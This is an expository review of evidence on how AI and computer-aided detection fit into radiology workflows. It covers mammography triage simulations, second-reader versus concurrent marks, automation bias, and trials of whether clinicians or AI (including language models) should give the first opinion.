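The third use was the best on both measures and saved about the same number of readings. The difference between the first two shows that the choice of remaining human reader also matters. Elhakim told RSNA that prospective studies are "crucial" before programmes adopt such simulated scenarios.

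The French programme double-reads only mammograms that the first radiologist considers normal or benign. In *AI as a Safety-Net Reader for Mammograms*, Tourasse and colleagues (2026) asked whether AI could identify which of these second readings are unnecessary. MedPath lists the study as a retrospective test of the MammoScreen software on images taken at six radiology centres between 2015 and 2019. According to its Syfrah entry, the study included only women whose first reading was normal or benign and who had a second reading on record.

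Murphy reports in *AI triage tool slashes breast cancer screening workloads by 77%* that the AI rated 76.6% of the 55,589 mammograms as low risk. An additional 183 recalls led to 12 cancer diagnoses, one of them in the low-risk group. Murphy attributes these recalls to the AI, but the registered design suggests that they came from the human second readings. If so, second readings found one cancer in about 42,600 low-risk cases and 11 in the other 13,000 or so.

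That would make most of the second readings a poor use of radiologists' time, although 12 cancers are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the share of these cancers in the low-risk group is 0.2% to 38%. The 77% reduction applies only to second readings. A radiologist would still read every mammogram first, so total readings for these women would fall by about 38%.

Moshina and colleagues tested a rule in which the AI, rather than a radiologist, reads first and radiologists read only the high-risk examinations. They used 30,724 Norwegian examinations by tomosynthesis, an X-ray technique that shows the breast in thin layers. Yao and Chae (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* that the rule could remove about 70% of the human reading and would miss 2.7% of the cancers found at screening.

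### Pooled results for each strategy

Sossavi and colleagues pooled 13 studies with about 1.03 million examinations. Nine of the studies were simulations on past cases. Their "triage" group includes designs that clear cases without a human reader. In the table, a ratio of 1 means no change from the conventional programme, and brackets show 95% confidence intervals. The workload columns give the range across all versions tested.

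| Strategy | Studies pooled | Cancers found | Recalls | Initial human readings | Arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage or clearing | 5 | 1.02 (0.98–1.07) | 0.89 (0.82–0.96) | 19% to 70% fewer | 29% fewer to no change |
| AI as an independent reader | 6 | 0.98 (0.92–1.05) | 1.12 (0.90–1.39) | Mostly 50% fewer | 21% fewer to 305% more |
| AI as a concurrent reader | 2 | 1.31 (0.90–1.91) | 0.97 (0.72–1.31) | No change | No change where reported |

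Sossavi and colleagues conclude that triage reduces work and recalls without losing cancers. The detection rate held steady partly because researchers usually chose thresholds that would preserve it. Recalls could not have risen in the simulations where the AI only cleared cases. MASAI, the only randomised trial in the group, was also the only study with a large rise in detection, from 203 to 244 cancers in groups of about 40,000 women. People still read every mammogram in MASAI, so it provides little evidence about clearing cases with no human reader.

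The results for AI as an independent reader vary with how each programme handles disagreements. The largest rise in recalls, from 2,390 to 4,551, was in a German simulation that recalled every woman whom either the radiologist or the AI flagged. The simulation had no consensus meeting, so 4,551 is the most recalls the design could produce.

The evidence on concurrent reading comes from only two studies, one in Spain and one in the US. Both compared sites before and after they introduced the AI, so other changes at the sites could have contributed to any difference in results.

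### Reading time saved in Norway

A large fall in the number of readings may save a programme relatively little time. Hovda and colleagues estimated that reading 247,122 mammograms took Norwegian radiologists 6.5 person-years in 2024. Replacing one of the two readers with AI would reduce this to 3.3 person-years. Reading would then take up 4.5% of radiologists' total work at the country's 16 breast centres, down from 9%.

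The rest of the screening work would remain. Consensus meetings took 2.9 person-years and the assessment of recalled women took 6.2. If disagreements with the AI raised the share of cases in consensus meetings from 7.2% to 10%, the meetings would take another 1.2 person-years, more than a third of the time saved. The estimated saving also assumes that each reading takes one minute. At the measured average of 41 seconds, it would be only about 2.2 person-years.

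### Readers' behaviour

Simulations reuse verdicts that radiologists gave while reading ordinary lists of mostly normal cases. Radiologists might judge the same cases differently if they were reading a more suspicious set or knew the AI's opinion. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a test in which radiologists read 60 mammograms with or without AI. On cancers that the AI missed, unaided readers had 32% higher sensitivity than those using it. A simulation that combines unaided verdicts with AI scores can't capture this effect.

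Raya-Povedano and colleagues acknowledged this problem in a simulation of radiologists reading only the most suspicious 30% of examinations, which used records from Córdoba, Spain. They couldn't tell how readers would perform on such a selection, AuntMinnie reports. They predicted fewer recalls, but when AITIC later tested the approach in practice, the recall rate was 14.8% higher than with double reading, according to the abstract on cancer.fr.

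The Córdoba simulation also shows that a drop in the number of readings can overstate the time saved. In one comparison, AI triage of tomosynthesis images replaced double reading of ordinary mammograms. The number of readings fell by 72%, from 31,974 to 8,830, but reading time fell by only 30%, from 222 to 156 hours, because tomosynthesis images take longer to read.

### Cancers that nobody investigated

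Doctors confirm a cancer only after further tests. If the AI flags a woman whom the original readers didn't recall, the records usually contain no such tests. The flag then counts as a false alarm unless she develops cancer later. Six of the 13 studies in the meta-analysis counted only cancers found at screening.

Longer follow-up fills part of this gap. A Dutch simulation, summarised on cancer.fr, linked 42,236 mammograms to four years of cancer registry data. AuntMinnie's *AI shows promise as second reader in breast cancer screening* reports 580 cancers: 291 found at the original screen, 102 interval cancers and 187 that appeared later. Counting only the cancers found at screening would have left half of them out of the comparison. With one reader and the AI, sensitivity was 8.4% higher than with double reading, but recalls rose from 1,244 to 2,112.

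Follow-up data can also overstate the AI's performance. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested Google's mammography software on 115,973 British examinations and found that it flagged 25% of later interval cancers. It marked the correct breast in 88% of these cases, but the place where the cancer appeared in only 58%. Some of the flags that missed the location may have been right by chance, and a doctor who followed them up might have found nothing.

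### Reconstructed arbitration

Replacing a reader with an AI system creates disagreements that never occurred in the original programme. Several of the simulations settle these with the original arbitration result or, if there was none, with the replaced second reader's verdict. For example, if both original readers passed a mammogram as normal and the AI flags it, there was no arbitration, so the simulation uses the second reader's verdict and the woman isn't recalled. This method therefore can't count any cancer that the AI flags but both readers missed. Sossavi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Marinovich and colleagues, who found that retrospective arbitration underestimates the effects on both cancer detection and recalls.

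Researchers can also count every cancer that the reader or the AI flags before arbitration. Counting this way, Kelly and colleagues found that replacing the second reader with the AI raised detection by 18% to 20%, depending on how the sites arbitrated. This method assumes that arbitrators would accept the AI's correct flags. In a study by Warren and colleagues, professionals who arbitrated afresh overruled most of the AI's correct flags for later interval cancers.

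The extra disagreements also take time to resolve. In the simulation by Kelly and colleagues, initial human readings fell by 46% but arbitration readings rose by 60%. They counted each arbitration reading as five ordinary ones, so the total workload fell by 32%.

### Thresholds at new sites

A simulation may also depend on a threshold that suits only one dataset. In an earlier Danish study by Elhakim and colleagues, which Sossavi and colleagues include in their tables, AI scores ran up to 10. Raising the threshold from 9.57 to 9.71 lowered the recall rate from 3.36% to 2.71% and cancer detection from 5.53 to 5.13 per 1,000. A software update or new X-ray machine that shifted scores by a similar amount could change the results noticeably.

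Kelly and colleagues saw a shift like this when they ran their AI in the background at two London screening services in 2023, with no effect on women's care. They had set the threshold using images from around 2016. The AI flagged 11.3% of women for recall at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the researchers raised the threshold, and the AI's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. Its ability to rank cases by risk had not deteriorated. In the older records, the AI's recall rate was already 10.9% for examinations from a newer model of one manufacturer's X-ray machine, compared with 6.3% for the older model.

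## Reader studies of computer marks shown during or after the first reading

In reader studies, radiologists read the same images with and without AI output, so these studies, unlike simulations, show how the output changes the way radiologists read. Many of them concern computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious spots on an image. The radiologist decides what each marked spot is. The marks can appear after the radiologist's first reading (CAD as a second reader) or during it (CAD as a concurrent reader).

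### One reading in each mode

To check a chest CT scan for lung nodules, a radiologist scrolls through a stack of images, each showing a thin slice of the chest. Nodules are small round spots, and a few of them are early cancers. In second-reader mode, the radiologist first goes through the whole stack without the software's marks and records the nodules they find. The marks then appear, and the radiologist checks each one, dismisses those that fall on blood vessels or scars, and adds any nodule missed in the first pass. This second pass covers mainly the marked spots, so a nodule that both the radiologist and the software missed will probably stay missed.

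In concurrent mode, the marks are visible from the first slice. The radiologist checks them while scrolling and searches the rest of the lung in the same pass. This avoids going through the scan twice, but the radiologist searches the unmarked areas only once, already knowing that the software found nothing there, and may search them less carefully.

Beyer, Zierott and colleagues (2007), in *Comparison of sensitivity and reading time for the use of computer-aided detection*, timed readings of 50 chest CT scans with computer marks shown either during or after the first reading. Reading without marks took 294 seconds on average, and checking the marks afterwards brought the total to 337 seconds. Reading with marks from the start took 274 seconds. Over 40 scans, showing the marks from the start would save 42 minutes compared with showing them afterwards.

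Second-reader mode can't lower sensitivity as long as radiologists keep everything they found on the first pass, but it can if they drop findings because the software didn't mark them.

### The multi-reader, multi-case design

In most of these experiments, several radiologists each read the same set of cases under every condition. Researchers can then compare each radiologist's results with and without marks, which matters because skill varies widely between radiologists. The researchers leave a washout period, usually of some weeks, between two readings of the same case so that the radiologists forget the images.

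The order of the sessions can still distort the result. Beyer's four radiologists all used concurrent marks first, then second-reader mode after a median of 14 weeks, so anything they had learned or remembered would have favoured second-reader mode. Random ordering avoids this problem. *Assessment of the Incremental Benefit of Computer-Aided Detection (CAD)* describes an experiment in which experienced radiologists read scans in three batches at least a month apart, and the researchers randomised the order of the modes and the cases.

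Second-reader mode needs no washout period for its unaided comparison, because radiologists read unaided in the first half of each session. However, they know that marks will follow, so they may search less carefully than they would if no marks were coming.

If six radiologists each look for the same 340 nodules, their 2,040 results are not independent, because all six may miss the same faint nodule and one hurried radiologist may miss many. A proper analysis accounts for chance in the selection of both readers and cases. Singh, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, couldn't do this in their review of seven studies of lung-nodule marks because none of the studies had published results by reader and case. They warn that their pooled confidence intervals are probably too narrow.

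### Lung nodules on CT

Beyer's radiologists found 68% of nodules larger than 4 mm without marks, 68% with concurrent marks and 75% with the software as a second reader. Showing the marks from the start saved time but did not increase the share of these nodules found. The radiologists may have found some extra nodules because of the marks and missed others because they searched the unmarked areas less carefully. Some of the gain in second-reader mode could have come from the extra 43 seconds of looking. To separate the effect of the marks from that of the extra time, the researchers would have needed a group that looked twice without marks.

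Other early comparisons had conflicting results. AuntMinnie's *Lung CAD performs best as second reader* reports that researchers in Verona also found the highest sensitivity in second-reader mode, but reading took significantly longer. AuntMinnie's *Concurrent lung CAD equivalent to second read* (2010) reports that a team at Kobe University found concurrent reading much faster and about as accurate, with no significant benefit from reading unaided first.

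The table gives the sensitivities and false positives that Singh and colleagues collected. The studies counted false positives differently, so the false-positive figures are comparable only within a row.

| Study | Mode | Sensitivity without and with marks | False positives per scan without and with marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roos, 2010 | Second reader | 53% → 69% | 1.15 → 1.45 |
| Foti, 2010 | Second reader | 74% → 86% | 0.56 → 0.53 |
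| Bogoni, 2012 | Second reader | 44% → 57% | 0.07 → 0.15 |
| Kozuka, 2020 | Second reader | 21% → 38% | 1.11 → 2.97 |
| Hsu, 2021 | Second reader | 64% → 82% | Not given |
| Hsu, 2021 | Concurrent reader | 64% → 80% | Not given |
| Takaishi, 2020 | Concurrent reader | 72% → 84% | Not given |
| Murchison, 2022 | Concurrent reader | 72% → 80% | 0.11 → 0.16 |

Hsu's study, in which six radiologists read 150 scans in Taiwan, is the only one in the table with a sensitivity for both modes. The two sensitivities differed by 2 points, compared with 7 in Beyer's experiment. Newer software that marks more of the nodules would narrow the gap, because radiologists who rely on it would miss fewer nodules, but the two studies also differed in their scans and readers.

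Readers usually made more false positives with the marks as well. In Kozuka's study, two radiologists with one and five years of experience found almost twice as many nodules with the marks and made almost three times as many false positives.

The pooled reading times are too uncertain to be very useful. Second-reader mode added 78 seconds on average and concurrent mode saved 11 seconds, but neither difference was statistically significant. The confidence interval for concurrent mode, based on two studies, runs from about eight minutes faster to eight minutes slower.

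Marks made by people have similar effects. In *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers*, radiologists in a British lung-screening trial read scans that radiographers, the staff who take the images, had marked. Most of the radiologists found more nodules, and on average they read faster, but they also made more false calls.

### Polyps on CT colonography

CT colonography is a scan of the bowel for polyps, growths that can turn into cancer. In *CT colonography*, Taylor, Charman and colleagues had ten radiologists each read 25 scans to compare marks shown during the reading (concurrent mode) with marks shown after it (second-reader mode). Checking the marks after a full reading added 3.7 minutes, according to Health Imaging's *Concurrent CAD utilization speeds CT colonography interpretations*. The researchers found no clear difference between the modes for polyps of 6 mm or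 more, but when they included polyps of 1 to 5 mm, the odds of detection were 30% higher in second-reader mode. They concluded that concurrent marks made better use of radiologists' time.

A later experiment, *Incremental benefit of computer-aided detection* (2011), favoured second-reader mode. According to AuntMinnie's *Second-reader CAD improves VC sensitivity*, the radiologists identified 7.0 percentage points more of the patients with polyps in second-reader mode and 4.5 points more with concurrent marks. Specificity fell by 2.5 and 2.2 points respectively. The software placed an average of 13.6 false marks per patient, so the radiologists must have dismissed nearly all of them.

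The confidence intervals for the two gains overlap widely (4.0 to 9.8 points and 0.8 to 8.2). The difference was clearer for individual polyps. Second-reader mode raised detection of polyps of 6 mm or more by 9.0 points, whereas concurrent marks helped only with polyps of 5 mm or less. This conflicts with Taylor's result for the larger polyps, which are more dangerous.

### Concurrent marks in tomosynthesis

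Tomosynthesis already takes a long time to read, and a second pass would add to it, so developers mostly offered marks from the start of the reading. One system takes a suspicious spot from the layer where it is clearest and blends it into a single overview image. Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, cite studies in which AI cut reading time by 23% to 29% without loss of accuracy.

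These studies are good evidence that marks can save time in long examinations, but they can't show whether second-reader mode would have found more cancers. In their recommendations for the European Society of Breast Imaging, Schiaffino and colleagues say radiologists may use AI concurrently for tomosynthesis, but they consider the evidence too limited to recommend it.

### Eye movements with newer tools

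Experiments from 2025 and 2026 with deep-learning tools, which learn from large sets of labelled images, have mostly compared AI-assisted reading with unaided reading, rather than marks shown during the first reading with marks shown after it. Jessie Gommers, who led one of the experiments, said in AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* that her group was running further studies to find when best to show the AI's output.

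Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, had 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, while a camera tracked their eyes. Accuracy, measured as the chance that a radiologist rates a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy case, rose from 93% to 97% with AI. Reading a mammogram took about 30 seconds with or without AI. With AI, the radiologists' gaze covered 9.5% of the breast area instead of 11.1%, and they looked at the spot with the cancer for 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4. Searching this way is efficient if the AI has marked the right spot.

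In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) used the 60-mammogram test that Hall describes to study how readers perform when AI misses a cancer. On the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it.

On 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, readers' specificity unexpectedly rose from 21% to 39% with AI. In one of these cases, described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, six of the ten readers flagged a healthy spot without AI, but only two did with it. The AI had given its marks suspicion scores of only 10% and 35%, which may have reassured the readers.

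Both changes mean that the readers flagged fewer cases. They all did the unaided round first, so a general drift towards fewer recalls could explain part of the result. However, Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that eye tracking showed a change in the readers' search only on cases where the AI was wrong, which suggests that the AI also contributed.

Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite effect on search in a small Japanese experiment, *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*. They showed three radiologists 180 chest X-rays with simulated AI boxes, and later the same images without boxes. On images where the box was correct, the radiologists took 4.9 seconds longer with it and looked at more of the lungs. The session with boxes always came first, so the radiologists were also less familiar with the images then.

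The three radiologists differed greatly in how much they relied on the boxes. One followed them on 95% of the images. On 12 images with a nodule but no box, this radiologist found 2 nodules in the session with boxes and 8 in the session without. The other two did slightly better on those images in the session with boxes. An average over readers would hide this difference.

Newer tools don't reliably save time either. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy* covers a 2026 experiment in Munich in which five radiologists read X-rays from 1,200 patients with each of four commercial AI products. Three of the radiologists were 6 to 17 seconds faster per case with AI, but accuracy didn't improve. In *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection*, AI made a junior radiologist 15 seconds slower and a senior radiologist 14 seconds slower.

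### Mammography CAD in American practice

The US Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammography in 1998. Vendors sold it as a second reader, meaning radiologists should finish their own reading before turning on the marks. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began paying more for it in 2002. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) report in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* that radiologists used CAD on fewer than 5% of screening mammograms in 2001 and on 74% of those in the Medicare population by 2008.

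AuntMinnie's *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism* describes the first large study of CAD's results, led by Joshua Fenton. The study covered more than 222,000 women at 43 clinics between 1998 and 2002. Seven clinics introduced CAD during that time, so the team could compare their results before and after. Lehman and colleagues later compared digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, 495,818 read with CAD and 129,807 read without it.

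| Measure | Fenton: before CAD | Fenton: after CAD | Lehman: without CAD | Lehman: with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Recall rate | 10.1% | 13.2% | 9.1% | 8.7% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

In Fenton's study, recalls rose by almost a third and biopsies by a fifth, with no clear rise in cancers found. The increase in sensitivity could have been due to chance, since only 156 women at the seven clinics had cancer after CAD was introduced. Lehman's much larger study found no gain on any measure of accuracy. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD made no difference, so inexperience with the software is unlikely to explain the result.

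Neither study was a randomised trial, and one American study reached a different conclusion. Gromet reviewed 231,221 mammograms and found that CAD raised a single reader's sensitivity with only a small rise in recalls, according to AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*. Lehman and colleagues class Gromet's study among those that relied on historical comparisons, in which other changes over time can affect the result.

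### Why the marks didn't help

Too many false marks could explain Fenton's results. Lehman and colleagues calculated that even if CAD raised sensitivity by 20%, radiologists would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks for each additional cancer found. Radiologists who act on even a few of these marks will recall many more healthy women. However, in Lehman's data, radiologists did not recall women more often with CAD, and they still found no more cancers.

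Radiologists may have learned to ignore the marks. Lehman and colleagues cite a large reader study of digital mammograms in which CAD had no effect on radiologists' judgments. But radiologists in everyday practice can't have ignored every mark, because they found more cases of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer confined to the milk ducts, with CAD (1.2 per 1,000 mammograms) than without it (0.9). These cancers often show up as tiny calcium deposits, which CAD is good at marking.

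A third possibility is that radiologists turned on the marks early and skipped the unaided first look. They would then have missed more of the cancers that CAD failed to mark. Among 107 radiologists who worked both with and without CAD, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without, which fits this explanation. Lehman and colleagues also cite an experiment in which radiologists were less likely to flag certain visible lesions when CAD had not marked them.

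Half of the 107 radiologists used CAD for at least 93% of their mammograms, so the comparison includes relatively few readings without it, and the radiologists may have done those at clinics with different patients. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about the result. Neither American study recorded when the radiologists turned on the marks. A radiologist who completed the first look before turning them on, and then dropped a finding that CAD had not marked, would have produced the same pattern.

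### Choosing between the modes

Second-reader mode is the better choice when a missed finding could do serious harm and radiologists have time for a second reading. It also suits trainees. Singh and colleagues warn that trainees who always see marks from the start may never learn to search an image alone.

Concurrent mode is better for long examinations and short-staffed departments, provided that the software misses few cancers. Otherwise, the loss in sensitivity on unmarked cancers can outweigh the gain on marked ones. In Taib's test, marks lowered sensitivity on unmarked cancers from 71% to 39%. If they also raised sensitivity on marked cancers from a hypothetical 80% to 90%, a radiologist would find more cancers overall only if the software marked more than about 76% of them. A hospital would need to measure all four figures with its own readers.

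### From the laboratory to the clinic

Researchers control when the marks appear in a reader study, but a radiologist in a hurry may be able to show them at once in a clinic. A hospital that wants the benefit of second reading could configure its software to hide the marks until the radiologist has recorded a first judgment.

Reader studies also include a far higher proportion of patients with disease than clinics do. Suppose software marks 90% of women with cancer and 20% of healthy women. If half the women in a test have cancer, as in the experiment by Gommers and colleagues, 82% of the marked women have it. In a screening programme where 0.4% of women have cancer, fewer than 2% of the marked women do. A radiologist who trusts the marks in the test could reasonably learn to dismiss them in the clinic. Jeremy Wolfe raised this concern in an editorial on that experiment, covered by Diagnostic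 Imaging (2025), and called for a test with cancer as rare as it is in real screening.

The time AI saves also depends on the mix of cases. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging* cites mammography screening data in which AI shortened the reading of normal cases and slightly lengthened the reading of abnormal ones. A test set with many cancers can therefore understate the time AI would save in screening.

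## Experiments on whether the clinician or the AI goes first

Many newer AI systems give a diagnosis rather than only marking suspicious spots. Several experiments have tested whether clinicians decide better if they see that diagnosis before or after forming their own.

### Arguments for each order

People who have just seen an answer tend to stay close to it, even when it is wrong, an effect psychologists call anchoring. A clinician who sees the AI's diagnosis first may look mainly for evidence that fits it. If clinicians write down their own diagnosis first, they can compare it with the AI's and look at the case again if the two differ. The hospital also gets a record of what the clinician would have decided alone.

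But clinicians can also anchor on their own answers. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, cite research showing that people find it hard to reverse a decision and feel more regret when they do, even if the outcome improves. Reopening a finished case also takes effort, much like returning to a task after an interruption.

Having the clinician answer first should therefore help when the AI is wrong, and do harm when the AI is right and the clinician is wrong. These effects can cancel out, so an experiment that reports only overall accuracy can miss both, even if they are large. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, an experiment with trainee teachers, found that judging first protected participants against misleading advice, but didn't measure the mental processes behind the effect.

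### Veterinary radiologists with and without a first answer

Fogliato and colleagues compared the two orders with 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet-care company Mars. The radiologists looked at X-rays of 40 dogs and decided whether each of 33 findings was present. The AI's output was a confidence score for each finding, with a red triangle next to any that scored at least 60%. Eleven radiologists saw this output together with the image. The other eight answered first, then saw the output and could change their answers. A finding counted as present if at least half of a separate panel of experts had identified it.

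| Measure | AI output from the start | AI output after a first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Flagged findings that the radiologist also identified | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy on the clearest findings when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on the clearest findings when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Images on which the radiologist found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

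The 4-point difference on cases where the AI was wrong could easily be due to chance. Taken at face value, the figures mean that showing the AI's output from the start raises accuracy by 2 points when the AI is right and lowers it by 4 when it is wrong. If all errors are equally bad, showing the output from the start would be better whenever the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time, and this AI was right on 94% of all findings.

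Overall accuracy was 91% when radiologists saw the AI's output from the start and 90% when they gave a first answer before seeing it, both below the AI's 94%. These figures are a poor measure of skill because only 7% of the findings were present, so a radiologist who marked nothing would have scored 93%.

The radiologists who answered first rarely used the AI's advice. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, and only 5% of those that conflicted with the AI. The advice can't have changed their accuracy by more than 0.7 percentage points, so they were working almost unaided. They stayed independent of the AI more because they left their answers alone than because they weighed its advice carefully.

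Part of the anchoring came from the red triangles. Radiologists who saw the output from the start identified 48% of findings with scores between 60% and 65%, which had a triangle, but only 20% of those just below 60%, which had none. In the other group, the figures were 40% and 25%. Removing the triangles but keeping the scores might therefore reduce anchoring, even if the order stayed the same. The difference in agreement came mostly from less serious findings. When the AI flagged a critical finding, radiologists identified it about equally often in either order (67% and 65%).

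Extra time is unlikely to explain the results, since both groups spent about 190 seconds per image on average. But individual radiologists varied so much that the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

### Forced first answers and forced delays

Requiring a first answer is a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think before they accept a suggestion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such steps with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals.

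Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing the suggestion. When the AI was wrong, participants who saw its suggestion immediately picked the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% for those who had one of the extra steps and 49% for people who had no AI help on the same meals. The extra steps prevented less than half of the loss in accuracy from wrong advice.

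Across all meals, accuracy was almost the same with the forcing steps (57%) as without them (56%). Both averages were higher than the 42% for people working alone and lower than the AI's 75%. Given the AI's accuracy, these figures imply that the forcing steps lowered people's accuracy from about 72% to 67% when its advice was correct.

The three forcing steps did not differ significantly from one another. Asking people to answer first may therefore have worked no better than making them wait, which also gives them time to form their own opinion. The participants were laypeople with little at stake, and a radiologist with a long list of cases may respond differently to a forced delay.

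### Second looks and explanations

Yin, Ngiam and colleagues, in *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, found a clearer advantage in having physicians answer first. Physicians diagnosed cases while thinking aloud, either without AI, with AI advice from the start, or with AI advice after a first diagnosis. They were most accurate when the advice came after a first diagnosis and least accurate without AI. Physicians who had answered first were better at telling right advice from wrong, and they gained more from good advice that contradicted them.

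The veterinary radiologists, by contrast, seldom changed an answer. The AI in Yin's experiment gave reasons for its advice, and physicians who had already made a diagnosis engaged with those reasons more actively. The radiologists saw only scores and triangles. Thinking aloud may also have made the physicians more thorough than they would be in a clinic.

Some of the benefit of answering first could come from looking at the case a second time, as with computer marks shown after a first reading. Neither experiment had a group that reviewed its own answers without AI.

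In *Painting the black box white* (2022), 44 cardiology residents and specialists read electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. One group gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's diagnosis, revised their own, read an explanation and then gave a final answer. The other group saw the AI's diagnosis from the start and answered once, without reading an explanation. Any difference between the groups' results could therefore come from the order, the two chances to revise or the explanation.

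In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, people judged whether two photographs showed the same person. In one condition, they answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs. They kept their answer 84% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong, and 41% of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right. Their overall accuracy was not significantly different when they saw the AI's answer from the start.

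### Trials with language models

Language models can explain a diagnosis in fluent prose, which may make their advice more persuasive than a score. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American doctors a version of GPT-4 and an hour to work through up to six written cases. One group of 43 wrote their own answers using ordinary medical references, then pasted them into the system along with the case. The other 27 pasted in only the case and read the AI's answer before writing their own.

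The system could also write a synthesis in the form of a table showing where the doctor and the AI agreed and disagreed, with a short critique of each diagnosis. The doctor could then discuss the case with the AI before submitting a final answer.

| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctor without AI | 75% |
| Doctor first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then doctor | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

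The difference between the two orders could be due to chance. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.7 points in favour of the doctor going first to 7.6 points in favour of the AI going first. The trial was large enough to reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more. On the final diagnosis and the next steps in care, doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher, with an interval of 1.1 to 16 points. The experiment with 227 radiologists that Rajpurkar cites found no effect of order on the quality of decisions.

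Everett's groups differed in how they saw the synthesis as well as in order. Doctors who answered first saw it immediately after the AI's advice, while for the others it was optional. Every doctor had access to it, so the trial can't show how much it added. An earlier trial with the same cases and an ordinary chatbot found no significant benefit for doctors, and Everett and colleagues credit their collaborative design for the improvement. However, 32% of the doctors in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the new one.

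The score of 75% without AI comes from the first answers of the doctors who later saw the AI's advice, so their rise to 82% includes any gain from a second look alone. These doctors spent 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 in the group that saw the AI's advice first. Excluding six doctors who had not followed the instructions widened the gap to 92 seconds and made it statistically significant. The doctors who took longer did not score higher than the other group.

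Doctors who answered first scored higher on the diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases after seeing the AI's advice, and lower in 12. Everett and colleagues don't report how often the AI was wrong in those 12 cases, so doctors may have misused good advice in some of them.

Other trials test more directly how AI errors affect clinicians. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians with training in AI received advice from a language model. Their average diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% when the advice contained no errors and 73.3% when some of it was flawed. The trial did not compare physician-first and AI-first workflows.

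In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians answered alone before seeing a language model's advice. When wrong advice contradicted a correct first answer, they kept their answer only 65% of the time. They kept 92% of these correct answers if they judged that the model's citation didn't support the wrong advice, but only 35% if they judged that it did. They also adopted correct advice more often when it had a supporting citation (77% versus 34%). Because the physicians judged the support, they may have seen more of it in advice they already found plausible. Even so, recording an answer first did little to stop them from switching to wrong advice that seemed well sourced.

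Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, studied AI advice on skin conditions with 623 laypeople and 153 primary care physicians. According to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, both groups deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgment. Physicians deferred particularly strongly when they saw a language model's explanation first. Even so, when the AI was wrong, physicians' average accuracy held steady, while laypeople's fell by about 21% with language model explanations.

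### Second readers who know that the first reader was an AI

In double reading, the first opinion can come from a colleague or an AI system, and the second reader may not know which. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) tested whether the source of the first opinion, or knowing that source, affects the second reading. Four radiologists read mammograms from 220 women, with 95 cancers among them, and saw the first reader's marks from the start. The researchers randomized whether the marks came from the AI or from one of five other radiologists, and whether the second reader knew the source. Marks from the AI and the radiologists looked the same. The second reader could accept, reject or add marks, and made the final decision.

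Second readers corrected an error by the first reader in 19.1% of cases when they knew the source of the marks and 13.6% when they didn't. The researchers randomly assigned whether second readers knew the source, and the marks looked identical, so the experiment separates the effect of knowing the source from the effect of the marks' appearance.

Final accuracy was still lower when the AI went first (80.8%) than when a colleague did (85.0%). The AI alone had a specificity of 71.5%, compared with 84.5% for the human first readers, so it gave the second readers many more false alarms. When the first readings were equally accurate, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high after the AI as after a colleague. This suggests that radiologists checked the AI's marks more critically, but the AI's mistakes may also have been easier to recognise. Second readers corrected 63% of the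 AI's false marks on large benign calcium deposits but only 21% of those on benign masses.

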